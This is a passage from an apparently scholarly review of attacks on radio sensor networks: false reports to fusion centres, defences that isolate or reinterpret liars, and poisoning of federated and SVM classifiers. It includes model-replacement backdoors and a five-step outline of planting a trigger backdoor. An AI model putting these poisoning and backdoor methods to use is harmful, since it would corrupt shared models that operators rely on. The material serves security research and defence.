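This fraction is one half only if honest nodes never err. It is 44% for nodes with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and 17% for poor nodes with d = 0.6 and f = 0.4. Honest nodes' errors matter now because the attacker's nodes no longer make the same errors. The cheap, badly placed receivers that a volunteer network relies on would be especially easy to outweigh.

Collusion has part of the same effect, because it gives the attackers a better estimate of the truth. Suppose five poor nodes (d = 0.6, f = 0.4) take a private majority vote and all report the opposite. Their vote is right 68% of the time instead of 60%. In a network of 14 nodes, those five can close the gap between the average reported rates, whereas attackers working alone would need seven. But a fusion centre that looks for nodes that always send the same bit as each other can spot the five and still get some information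 from the rest. In their 2011 study of cooperative sensing, Rawat, Anand, Chen and Varshney dropped the assumption that attackers know the truth. According to Kallas, nodes that attack independently and rely on their own readings cannot blind the fusion centre while α is below one half.

### Unreliable links and relays

The calculations above assume that reports reach the fusion centre intact. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its network model, the nodes may move, and their reports pass through several relays, each of which can corrupt a bit. A reconfigurable intelligent surface (RIS), a panel of small elements that reflect radio waves with adjustable phase, helps the nodes detect the licence holder's signal.

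Zhang, Song and colleagues find that an attacker doesn't need to know each node's current detection and false-alarm probabilities or each link's error rate, all of which can change quickly. When the share of compromised nodes, α, is at most 0.5, the best attack is for those nodes to always flip their reports. Above 0.5, any attack with α(p₁₀ + p₀₁) = 1 makes every report worthless, whatever the state of the links. The damage depends largely on α, and an attacker with little equipment and no measurements of the network can do as much damage as a sophisticated one.

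The result for α up to 0.5 is not fully general. Its derivation mostly compares attacks in which p₁₀ and p₀₁ are equal, and it assumes that every node is right more than half the time both when a transmitter is on the air and when it is not. It also measures an attack by how little information each report gives the fusion centre, and ignores how rare transmissions are. The example in which a transmitter is on the air 5% of the time and the attacker should flip only 0s therefore does not contradict the result, but it shows that the best attack depends on the attacker's goal.

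### Finding the liars over several time slots

A fusion centre can tell compromised nodes from honest ones much better if it examines each node's reports over several time slots, or over several channels in the same slot.

The simplest method, which Kallas takes from Rawat and his co-authors, counts mismatches:

1. In each of m slots, the fusion centre makes a provisional decision by a k-out-of-n vote.
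2. It gives each node a score equal to the number of slots in which the node agreed with that decision.
3. It discards every node whose score is below a threshold η.
4. It repeats the vote for each slot with the remaining nodes.

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an honest node disagrees with the truth in about one slot in ten, and a constant flipper in about nine in ten. The two are easy to separate if the provisional decisions are right. But those decisions depend partly on the attacker's reports, and as α approaches one half they are wrong so often that honest nodes look suspicious too. In a study in Kallas's review, majority voting with a similar count isolated attackers with a probability above 95% while they made up less than 40% of the network, and almost never isolated an honest node.

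Kallas calls this count a hard measure because it treats every mismatch alike, and proposes a soft measure. For each slot, the fusion centre uses all the reports to calculate the probabilities that the node actually measured a 1 and that it measured a 0. The node's score for the slot is the absolute value of the logarithm of their ratio. If a node reports a 0 while nearly everyone else reports a 1, the evidence about what it measured conflicts and the score is lower. When the other reports are evenly split, the node gets the same small score whichever bit it sent. Disagreeing in a close vote, which may be no fault of the node's, therefore hardly changes its score.

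Kallas tested both measures in simulations of 100 nodes with d = 0.8 and f = 0.2, 46 of them compromised, over four slots. With constant flipping and no isolation, the network's decision was wrong 27% of the time. Hard isolation reduced this to 19.8% and soft isolation to 13.8%. An attacker could avoid suspicion by flipping less often, but this caused far fewer errors. When the compromised nodes flipped 80% of their bits, the error rate under hard isolation was below 3%. Constant flipping was therefore the attacker's best choice against both methods.

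A more patient attacker can exploit a known threshold. In the "hit-and-run" attack that Kallas describes, a malicious node estimates how suspicious it looks, sends false reports while its record is good enough, and reports honestly when it is close to being excluded. One defence gives a node a point each time its suspicion level rises too high and bans it permanently after enough points. In simulations this worked against up to three attackers, but it can also ban honest nodes that had a temporary fault.

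Another approach compares each node's reports with the pattern expected of an honest node. It does not rely on the vote, so it can work even when most nodes are compromised, although Abrardo and colleagues note that it needs a very long record. It fails when false reports follow the same overall pattern as honest ones. For example, if a transmitter is on the air half the time and errors are symmetric, honest nodes and nodes that always flip their reports both send a 1 half the time. If the transmitter is on the air 10% of the time, a node with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 sends a 1 in 18% of slots when honest and in 82% when it always flips. Rare signals therefore weaken the vote but make constant flipping easier to detect, unless the attacker adjusts its flipping to match the honest rate.

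### Using the false reports as evidence

Discarding a suspected node's reports can waste information. If the fusion centre knows that a node always flips its bits, it can reverse them and recover the node's measurements, so the node is as informative as an honest one. Abrardo and colleagues use this in a rule that decides all the time slots together, a form of joint decoding.

The fusion centre considers every possible sequence of states over T slots, such as "on, off, off, on", and asks how well each one explains the reports. Let ε be the probability that an honest node errs and δ the probability that a compromised node sends a wrong report. If node i agrees with the proposed sequence in eᵢ of the T slots, it contributes the factor

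(1 − α)(1 − ε)^eᵢ ε^(T−eᵢ) + α(1 − δ)^eᵢ δ^(T−eᵢ).

The first term covers the case where the node is honest, and the second the case where it is compromised. The fusion centre multiplies the factors for all nodes and chooses the sequence with the largest product. If ε = 0.1, α = 0.3 and compromised nodes always flip, then δ = 0.9. For a node that disagrees with a proposed sequence in all four slots, the second term is then nearly 3,000 times the first, so the node's reports count as evidence for that sequence.

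The number of sequences doubles with each extra slot, which limits the exact method to short records. The method also needs more computation if the fusion centre knows how many nodes are compromised but not which, since it must consider every group of that size. With eight compromised nodes among 20, there are 125,970 such groups. Kallas reorganises the calculation to take 104 steps for each sequence, and also offers an approximate method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of slots.

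### A game between the attacker and the fusion centre

To use the rule, the fusion centre needs a value for δ, which depends on how often the compromised nodes flip, and the attacker has no reason to reveal that frequency. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) models the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a flipping probability and the fusion centre picks the value it will assume. The attacker wants the error probability to be high and the fusion centre wants it low, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Kallas's thesis gives the results in detail.

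Kallas simulated 20 nodes, each with a 10% chance of a wrong measurement, over four and then ten slots. The table gives the network's error probability at the equilibrium for each method, under different assumptions about the information available to the fusion centre.

| What the fusion centre knows about the compromised nodes | Majority vote | Hard isolation, 4 slots | Joint decoding, 4 slots | Hard isolation, 10 slots | Joint decoding, 10 slots |
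|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each node is compromised with probability 0.4 | 23.9% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| Exactly 8 are compromised | 12.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 9 are compromised | 27.9% | 18.6% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 0.16% |
| Fewer than 10 are compromised | 15.4% | 8.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

The first two rows have the same average number of compromised nodes, but joint decoding over ten slots errs more than 400 times as often in the first row. This happens because constant flipping divides the nodes into two groups that contradict each other. After ten slots, the fusion centre can clearly distinguish the groups but can't tell which is honest. It accepts the larger group's reports, so it decides wrongly whenever the attacker holds a majority.

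If each of 20 nodes is compromised with probability 0.4, the attacker controls more than half of them in 12.8% of cases and exactly half in another 11.7%. A fusion centre that always errs in the first case and guesses in the second would be wrong 18.6% of the time. The simulated error rate is 18.7%, so joint decoding has removed nearly every error except those that come from not knowing whether the attacker has the majority. A longer record cannot remove these errors, but a guarantee that fewer than ten nodes are compromised does, even if the exact number is unknown.

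The same assurance changes the attacker's best strategy. When nodes are compromised independently, the attacker does best by flipping every bit in every case Kallas simulated. If the fusion centre can use the fact that exactly six of the 20 nodes are compromised, it can identify them well enough to reverse their reports, so flipping every bit helps it. The attacker does better to flip half its bits at random, because random bits carry no information. At that equilibrium the network errs only 0.04% of the time, so even the attacker's best strategy does little damage.

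With eight compromised nodes, the attacker has to choose unpredictably between constant flipping and random bits, because the fusion centre could prepare for either strategy if the attacker always used it. Over four slots, the attacker should choose constant flipping with probability 0.82 and random bits with probability 0.18. Over ten slots, the fusion centre can identify the compromised nodes more easily, and the best probabilities become 0.08 and 0.92. Abrardo and colleagues had found the same two extremes in smaller networks where the fusion centre knows the flipping probability. With ten nodes, exactly four of them compromised, and ten slots, constant flipping produced an error of 0.1% and random bits an error of 1%.

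The game leaves out several things a real attacker could do. Its compromised nodes all flip their reports with the same probability and without coordination, and none learns the fusion rule by observing the network's decisions. Zhang, Song and colleagues describe a newer attack model in which a dominant attacker sets how often each helper attacks based on that helper's credibility. They report that this is stealthier and more destructive than a fixed pattern. The game also needs a fusion centre that keeps every node's reports, and there is no such centre in a network that decides by averaging between neighbours.

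An honest majority is the hardest of these assumptions to guarantee in practice. When two camps of sensors contradict each other symmetrically, a fusion centre cannot tell from the reports alone whether most sensors are honest. It needs outside evidence, such as reports from a few nodes that the operator guards or test transmissions at times the attacker cannot predict. An operator whose nodes all run the same software has particular reason to doubt that most of them are honest.

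## What can a compromised node do to a shared model during training?

During training, a compromised node sends thousands of numbers, and the standard aggregation rule does not limit their size, so a single node can in principle rewrite the shared model in one round. By comparison, a node that falsifies one bit during operation changes the count by one. The size of the network and the way the server picks nodes determine how often an attacker gets the chance and whether the honest nodes then repair the damage.

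### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard form of federated learning. Once the server has sent the current parameters W to m randomly chosen nodes, the round goes as follows:

1. Each node runs the model on a batch of its own examples and computes the loss L, which measures how wrong the answers are. It also computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way, replacing W with W − η∇L. The learning rate η is a small number such as 0.001. The node repeats this for every batch, often going through its data several times.
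2. The node sends back its new parameters Wᵢ, or equivalently the change Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W, along with the number of examples nᵢ that it used.
3. The server computes the new model W′ = W + Σ (nᵢ/n)Δᵢ, where n is the total number of examples.

If every node has the same number of examples, the last step is a plain mean. Suppose that nine of ten nodes send +1 for some parameter, and the tenth sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so the parameter falls by 1 instead of rising by 1. If the tenth node sends −109, the mean is −10. Adding honest nodes does not solve the problem, because the attacker can send a larger number, and can do so for every parameter in the model.

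An attacker can also inflate a compromised node's example count, nᵢ. The server cannot check this number because the recordings never leave the node. If nine nodes each report 1,000 examples and the tenth claims 9,000, the tenth has half the total weight even if its update looks ordinary.

### False data or a false update

In the simplest attacks, a compromised node corrupts its training data and then follows the training procedure correctly. In label flipping, the node gives its examples the wrong labels. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) replaces label c, out of C classes numbered from zero, with C − c − 1. With two classes, this swaps "free" and "busy". Pham and colleagues also test label-setting, in which a compromised node labels every channel busy or every channel free. Labeling every channel busy teaches the model to raise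 false alarms, which suits an exploiter, while labeling every channel free teaches it to miss transmitters.

Such attacks are fairly weak as long as most nodes are honest. Averaging updates from nodes with equal amounts of data is roughly like training one model on all their recordings together. If 30% of the nodes label everything busy, about 30% of the quiet recordings are mislabeled, but a good model will still classify a quiet channel correctly because most similar examples are labeled quiet. The model is likely to misclassify faint signals first, since they are already hard to classify.

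An attacker who controls the node's software can forge its update without using the data. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) lists typical methods, including multiplying the update by ten, reversing its sign and adding random noise. If three of ten nodes reverse their updates, the mean still points in the right direction but has 40% of its normal length, which only slows training. If the three also multiply their updates by ten, the mean is (7 − 30)/10 = −2.3 times the normal step, and training moves the model in the wrong direction.

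The most powerful version replaces the shared model outright. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced this attack. The attacker first trains a model X that behaves as it wants. Late in training the shared model has nearly settled, so the honest nodes' changes are small and roughly cancel out. The attacker then sends

Δ = m(X − W).

The server divides by m when it takes the mean, which undoes the multiplication and leaves W′ ≈ X. The attacker can do this without seeing anyone else's update, because it needs only W, which the server sends it, and a rough count of the nodes taking part.

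An update scaled to m times its normal size is easy to notice if the server inspects updates one by one. If k compromised nodes split the scaling, each needs to multiply its update by only m/k, which is less conspicuous. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this joint attack. Its attackers use it to replace a model that honest nodes have trained to withstand evasion with one that is accurate on ordinary inputs but easy to fool later.

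### What the attacker wants the model to get wrong

Some attackers only want to make the model perform badly. A general loss of accuracy does the most harm to the operator's confidence in the network, but the operator will notice it in any test.

An attacker who wants to hide a transmitter would prefer a model that fails only on that transmitter's channel. Suppose a model watches 16 channels, each busy 10% of the time, and the attacker makes it miss every transmission on one of them. Only 0.1/16, or about 0.6%, of its decisions become wrong, so its overall accuracy barely changes. The malicious updates are also harder to distinguish from honest ones. With 30% of the nodes compromised, a filter that Pham and colleagues designed caught every attacker who flipped labels on eight of 16 channels, but missed 99% of those who flipped labels on a single channel. An operator can still find such errors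 by testing the model on each channel separately.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model is right on every channel until the trigger appears. The trigger may be something the attacker adds to the input, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. It may also be a naturally occurring feature, in which case the backdoor works on inputs the attacker has never altered. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples, a backdoored image classifier labels all purple cars as birds.

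### How an attacker plants a backdoor

For a network that listens for transmitters, the trigger might be a short tone at the start of a transmission, and the false answer "nobody is transmitting". The attacker would proceed roughly like this:

1. Take the node's ordinary recordings with their correct labels.
2. Add copies of some busy recordings that contain the tone, and label them "free".
3. Train the current shared model on the mixture until it gives the right answer to the ordinary recordings and the false one to those with the tone.
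4. Scale up the change and send it to the server.
5. Transmit with the tone whenever the network should not notice.

The ordinary recordings in step 1 keep the model accurate, so nobody has a reason to discard it. If an operator tests the model on 15,000 recordings and none contains the tone, the test does not show how the model responds to the tone, and adding more recordings without the tone does not help.

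When an attacker mislabels quiet channels, honest nodes have many correctly labeled quiet recordings that weaken the attack. Backdoors also avoid this problem because no honest node has recordings with the tone, so every example of it in the network carries the attacker's label.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack on image classification and word prediction. A single attacker in one round gave the shared model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, compromising eight of them (0.01%) was enough for the backdoor to work half the time. An attacker who could only poison training data needed to compromise 400. They also showed how to evade detectors of unusual updates, by adding a term to the attacker's loss that penalises whatever the detector would flag.

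Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) studied a similar attack a few months later in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. A single compromised participant scales up its update to outweigh the others and makes the model confidently misclassify a few chosen inputs. To stay hidden, it alternates between training for the attack and training for ordinary accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this attacker must take part in every round, because the model otherwise forgets the misclassifications it was taught.

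A model may forget a backdoor after the attack because honest nodes keep training it on data that don't contain the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish over the following rounds for this reason. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could prevent this forgetting. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a later method, Chameleon, that keeps the backdoor working after the attackers have left. Even a short-lived backdoor may be enough for an attacker who needs to hide one transmission.

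### Experiments on radio signals

The clearest measurements on radio come from modulation classification, in which a model identifies how a transmitter encodes information in its waves. In *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023) simulated ten nodes that used 45,000 training signals to learn to distinguish ten kinds of modulation. After training round 25, three of the nodes turned malicious and distorted their signals without changing the labels. For each signal, a malicious node computed the small change that would most increase the shared model's loss and added it at a fixed power. The node then trained normally and sent its update without scaling it.

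| What three of ten nodes do to their own data | Loss of accuracy, nodes with similar data | Loss of accuracy, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Add the calculated distortion | over 31% | over 17% |
| Add random noise of the same power | about 14% | about 13% |
| Flip labels | about 5% | about 4% |

Heterogeneous data reduced the damage because each node held only three of the ten kinds of signal, and an attacker could spoil only the kinds it had. When nodes held similar data, one malicious node in ten lowered accuracy by 11%, and the loss grew roughly in proportion to the share of malicious nodes. Four attackers therefore did more damage in a smaller network, lowering accuracy by more than 30% among ten nodes and by 10% among 25.

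By Wang and colleagues' own figures, the distortion in the table carries about 65% as much power as the signal. They call it imperceptible because it looks like ordinary radio noise, but someone who inspected the recordings would see that they were unusually noisy. In a network of cheap receivers, that might not arouse suspicion.

*Federated Learning with Dual Attention for Robust Modulation Classification under Attacks* (Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) describes existing federated methods as vulnerable to poisoning when several receivers learn to classify signals together.

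Pham and colleagues simulated spectrum sensing with 100 nodes, 30 of which flipped their labels. The server drew ten nodes per round, and compromised nodes sometimes made up more than half of them. Accuracy then fell substantially, even when the server used the median instead of the mean. In the test with real signals, a single SDR made all the recordings over two days, and the simulation divided them evenly among the nodes. This makes the test less realistic, because data from receivers in different locations would differ more.

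Backdoors in radio are less well tested. Pham and colleagues consider them less feasible in spectrum sensing because an attacker can hardly tamper with the signals that honest nodes receive. They leave open what a jammer might do. Their objection is reasonable for spectrum sharing, where the signal being detected comes from a licence holder. In surveillance, however, the attacker may own the transmitter and can add the trigger to the signal before transmitting it.

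The trigger still has to survive transmission and the receiver's processing. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) addresses this problem for models that recognise individual transmitters. Such systems often convert IQ samples into frequencies before passing them to the model, which can change or remove a trigger designed for the raw samples. The attacker plants the backdoor in a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on general data and the operator then adapts. If every node starts from the same backdoored model, the attacker does not need to compromise any of them. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) reports a backdoor that strongly resisted the countermeasures tested.

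Both papers make radio backdoors look plausible, but they are weaker evidence on how many compromised nodes an attacker would need to plant one through federated training. A federated test on transmitter recognition would be particularly useful.

### How many compromised nodes are realistic?

Attack experiments commonly assume that the attacker controls a fifth or more of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this assumption makes no sense for large commercial systems. Google's keyboard app learns to predict words through federated learning and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. The four authors, two of whom worked at Google Research, tested much smaller shares of compromised participants, with plain averaging and no defence, and measured the accuracy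 of the resulting models.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of nodes | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. With existing robust aggregation rules, attackers who controlled 1% of the nodes reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Simple defenses worked as well as sophisticated ones, and limiting how much data each participant may contribute was very effective against poisoned data. The evidence that defended systems are robust is strong, but with plain averaging, one compromised node in 10,000 reduced accuracy on handwritten characters by ten percentage points.

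The model survives partly because attackers seldom take part in training. If a server draws 100 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, a compromised phone takes part in about one round in 100, and honest phones can repair the damage in between. In a network of 100 sensors, the smallest possible attack compromises one node, or 1% of the network. If the server draws ten nodes per round, that node takes part in about one round in ten. In a network of ten sensors that all take part every time, a compromised node takes part in every round.

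Shejwalkar and colleagues consider small federations of up to about 100 participants, such as banks and hospitals. They found poisoned data completely ineffective in these federations, even against plain averaging, and judged poisoned updates unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Sensor networks are often about as small, but few volunteers have signed a contract, and nodes in hostile territory are rarely maintained. By contrast, Tomsett and colleagues assume that military coalitions have to expect an adversary to be present. The finding about poisoned data does not fully apply to radio either. Label flipping was weak in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but their calculated distortions, which also alter only the data, reduced accuracy by over 31%.

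The argument about cost is weaker when sensors run the same software. A robust aggregation rule can probably cope with an attacker who captures two or three sensors out of 100, but a single flaw in shared software, like the one in the KiwiSDR, could let an attacker compromise nearly all of them and leave hardly any honest updates to combine. No single "realistic" value of α describes both cases.

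The argument in *Back to the Drawing Board* also concerns only general errors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor using eight of 80,000 participants, the same 0.01%.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test backdoor attacks under conditions they consider realistic. They simulate 100 nodes, compromise 1–10% of them, and draw ten nodes at random for each training round. The nodes have different data, different computing power and unreliable connections, and the attackers are not allowed to scale their updates. Attacks that had worked in almost every case under ideal conditions became inconsistent. On one tabular dataset, one attack remained effective but three others did poorly. On another, an attack reached a high success rate only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which would have exposed the attack.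 Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

Chen and colleagues base part of their case on probabilities that favour the defender. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 nodes to hold at least four of the ten places in nearly every round, but model replacement needs only one place in one round. They also call an attack lasting five rounds almost impossible, because the server picks a given node five times in a row with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But an attacker with ten nodes can use whichever one the server picks, and the chance that at least one of them takes part is 67% in a given round and 13% for five rounds in a row. Even an attacker with a single node can expect to be picked about ten times in 100 rounds.

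The ban on scaling is also important. Chen and colleagues defend it by arguing that scaled updates visibly reduce ordinary accuracy, so a careful attacker would avoid them, and *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks* similarly calls model replacement less realistic. This reasoning is fair for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months, but it does not apply to one who wants to ruin the model or needs the backdoor for only one night.

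Other recent work still finds serious damage. *XFED* (2026) tests attackers who do not communicate with each other, which makes a large attack easier to mount. In a network of 10,000 nodes, with 1% drawn each round, the damage grew as the compromised share rose from 1% to 30%, until the model was nearly unusable. A share near 30% is implausible for phones, but in a small sensor network it amounts to a few nodes.

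Operators have mostly not acted on this research. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for building or simulating federated learning, and only three of them offer a robust aggregation rule. Someone who sets up a sensor network with one of the other 11 will probably get the plain mean, which a single node can shift by any amount.

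## What did the software-defined radio surveillance experiment show?

In the radio experiment by Wang and colleagues, nodes that flipped their labels lowered accuracy by only about 5%. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip does far more harm. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues tested such an attacker on a simulated network of SDRs that learns to tell malicious transmitters from civilian ones. They also tested a defence that gives less weight to suspicious training examples. The defence reduced the damage from flipped labels, but a method from 1999 did better on the radio data under the two strongest attacks.

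### The simulated network

The nodes monitor an area where many people use radios and a few of them are planning harm. Everyone encrypts their messages, so the nodes have to classify transmitters by their traffic patterns. *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind the study, assumes that malicious transmitters behave at least somewhat differently from civilian ones, because detection would otherwise be impossible. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman helped fund the thesis.

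Weerasinghe and colleagues generated the traffic with OMNeT++, a program that simulates communication networks. They placed transmitters and nodes at random and modelled fading, interference, background noise and limited range, so some transmitters were out of range of every node. Each transmitter stayed on one channel, and each node could listen to all channels at once, which is an optimistic assumption for cheap SDRs.

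Each sample describes one transmitter with 39 numbers, or features. For each five-minute interval in an hour, the node records the average duration of the messages it received, their average length and the average time between them, which gives 36 features. The other three are the transmitter's carrier frequency, bandwidth and bit rate. The experiment used 364 samples for training and 91 for testing, with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

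### Splitting a support vector machine among five nodes

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Where the classes overlap, it allows some examples to lie too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, at a price. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ βᵢξᵢ,

where w sets the boundary's direction and a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i intrudes on the margin, C sets the price of intrusion, and βᵢ is the example's weight, which is 1 in an ordinary SVM. To classify a new input x, the SVM computes Σ aᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b and takes the sign. Here yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), b is a constant, and the kernel K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) measures similarity, from 1 for identical inputs down towards 0. The support vectors are the examples whose multiplier aᵢ is above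 zero.

Training also keeps every aᵢ at or below Cβᵢ, which limits how far a single false example can move the boundary. The single huge update that works against federated averaging therefore doesn't work here, and an attacker needs many false examples or well-chosen ones to move an SVM's boundary.

The multipliers normally have to satisfy Σ aᵢyᵢ = 0, a condition that ties together the examples of all the nodes. Weerasinghe and colleagues follow a method that Alpcan and Bauckhage published in 2009, which replaces the condition with a penalty so that each node can solve its own part of the problem:

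1. Each node starts with random multipliers for its own examples.
2. It trains on those examples, taking into account the support vectors it has received from the others.
3. It sends its own support vectors to the fusion centre, which passes them on to the other nodes.
4. The nodes repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy stops improving.

Every node can then classify a transmitter without sending its measurements elsewhere. But the nodes exchange support vectors, which are real training examples and so reveal more about the signals a node received than model parameters would.

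### Eight ways to poison the training data

Weerasinghe and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the 364 training labels (about 109) in five ways. One attack, random, chooses the labels by chance. The nearest attack flips the labels of the examples closest to the SVM's decision boundary, and farfirst flips those furthest from it. The two strongest attacks are alfa, which searches for the combination of flips that most increases the classifier's error, and alfa-tilt, which searches for the combination that most tilts the boundary. The attacker knows the whole training set and the SVM's settings. To flip labels in a real network, the attacker would have to get into the nodes, for instance with malware.

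The other three attacks change the features rather than the labels. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced the first in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. It is a gradient attack that moves training examples in the direction that most increases the error on other data. The restrained attack moves malicious examples part of the way towards innocent ones. The coordinate-greedy attack alters one feature at a time to make a malicious example look innocent with as little change as possible. An attacker could attempt all three without tampering with a node, by changing how the malicious transmitters communicate while the network is collecting its training data.

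### Giving suspicious examples less weight

A flipped example usually sits among examples of the other class. The defence looks for this using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours, and on a plane it quadruples it, so evenly spread data have a LID of about 1 on a line and 2 on a plane. If an example's k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to r_max, the estimate is

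LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_max)]⁻¹.

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7. Four neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because nothing is close by and then several examples appear at once. The defence uses this as follows:

1. For each example, calculate the LID among examples with the same label and again among examples with the other label, and divide the first by the second. A flipped example tends to be far from those that share its false label and close to the rest, so its ratio is high. With the two neighbourhoods above, the ratio is 12.5/1.7 = 7.4 for a flipped example and 0.14 for an honest one in the mirror-image position.
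2. Use the kernel to measure distance, replacing r with 1/K − 1 = exp(γr²) − 1. This gives the kernel version, K-LID. Each example keeps the same nearest neighbours, but the spacing between them changes, and the defender searches for the γ that best separates attacked examples from clean ones.
3. Estimate how K-LID is distributed among clean examples and among attacked ones. The likelihood ratio, p_clean/p_attacked, tells the defender how much more typical a given K-LID is of a clean example.
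4. Rescale these ratios to lie between 0.1 and 1, and fit a smooth curve to them: βᵢ = 0.55 − 0.45 tanh(a·K-LID − b). The weight is close to 1 for a low K-LID and falls towards 0.1 for a high one.
5. Train the SVM with these weights. An example with weight 0.1 can pull the boundary at most a tenth as hard as one with full weight.

The kernel version, K-LID, matters because ordinary LID can fail when the two classes are intertwined. Clean and attacked examples then have similar LID values, so nearly all of them get the same low weight. On one sound dataset, the result was sometimes worse than using no defence. K-LID has the same problem when 30% of the labels are false, because many neighbours of an example with a flipped label also have flipped labels.

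Step 3 is the weak point because the defender needs to know what attacked examples look like. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest simulating an attack, relying on experience, or asking an expert to sort a sample of the data. Their algorithm takes one distribution from the flipped examples and the other from the rest, and uses both to choose γ. The results therefore show how well the weighting works when the defender has information that a real operator would have to guess. *Defending SVMs against poisoning attacks* (2021) describes a similar problem across the field, finding that most robust SVMs either cannot withstand an adversary or depend on strong assumptions about the data or the attacker.

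### Results on the radio data

The table shows the percentage of transmitters that each method misclassified, averaged over attack rates from 0 to 30%. The least-squares SVM, the method from 1999, penalises the square of each error, which gives every training example some influence and stops a few from dominating.

| Attack | No defence | K-LID weighting | Least-squares SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 29.19% | 24.10% | 27.85% |
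| Nearest flips | 30.64% | 26.42% | 31.08% |
| Farfirst flips | 36.75% | 32.10% | 26.18% |
| Alfa flips | 41.23% | 31.98% | 25.54% |
| Alfa-tilt flips | 42.79% | 37.68% | 22.81% |
| Gradient attack on features | 30.38% | 29.47% | 28.29% |
| Restrained attack on features | 18.20% | 18.89% | 19.32% |
| Coordinate-greedy attack on features | 18.02% | 18.70% | 17.36% |

The damage depended heavily on which labels were flipped. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30%, the undefended classifier's error rose by 6 percentage points with random flips and by 34 with alfa. If the rise under alfa was roughly steady, the average error of 41% implies an increase from about 24% to 58%, which is worse than a coin toss.

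K-LID weighting lowered the error under all five label-flipping attacks, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It also did so on the study's five other datasets, which include handwritten digits and seismic readings. The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 10%, but across all 30 combinations of dataset and label-flipping attack, the average is 3.8 percentage points, and 10 points is close to the best case.

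K-LID weighting was the best of the four methods in 21 of the 30 combinations, and Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that giving suspicious examples less weight works better than spreading influence over all examples. On the radio data, however, the least-squares SVM clearly performed best under the three most damaging attacks. A surveillance network operator who had only these radio results would have good reason to choose the least-squares SVM, the older method.

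Oddly, the older method's error was lower under alfa-tilt than under random flips, probably because alfa-tilt picks labels to harm an ordinary SVM and those labels happen to do less harm to a least-squares SVM. An attacker who knew that the operator used least squares could pick different labels. The experiments also did not test K-LID weighting against an attacker who plans around it, which the paper leaves for further study. The fourth method, which assumes that every label has the same chance of being false, erred 33.41% of the time under both alfa and alfa-tilt. Agreement to two decimals suggests a copying error or a classifier whose results did not depend on which labels had changed.

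K-LID weighting made the error slightly worse under the restrained and coordinate-greedy attacks, but this matters little. The restrained attack had raised the undefended error by only 0.9 points, so the defence had almost no added error to correct, and the 0.7-point difference is less than one sample in a test set of 91. The gradient attack is more worrying because it raised the undefended error by 22.3 points, and the defence reduced the average error by less than one point.

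The rows for features and labels are hard to compare. If errors grew with the attack rate, the undefended classifier must have misclassified at least 23% of transmitters before any attack in the random-flip experiment, but only about 18% in the restrained one. Even an 18% error rate is poor for surveillance. Weerasinghe and colleagues report only the overall error and do not separate missed malicious transmitters from false alarms, although the two have very different consequences for an operator.

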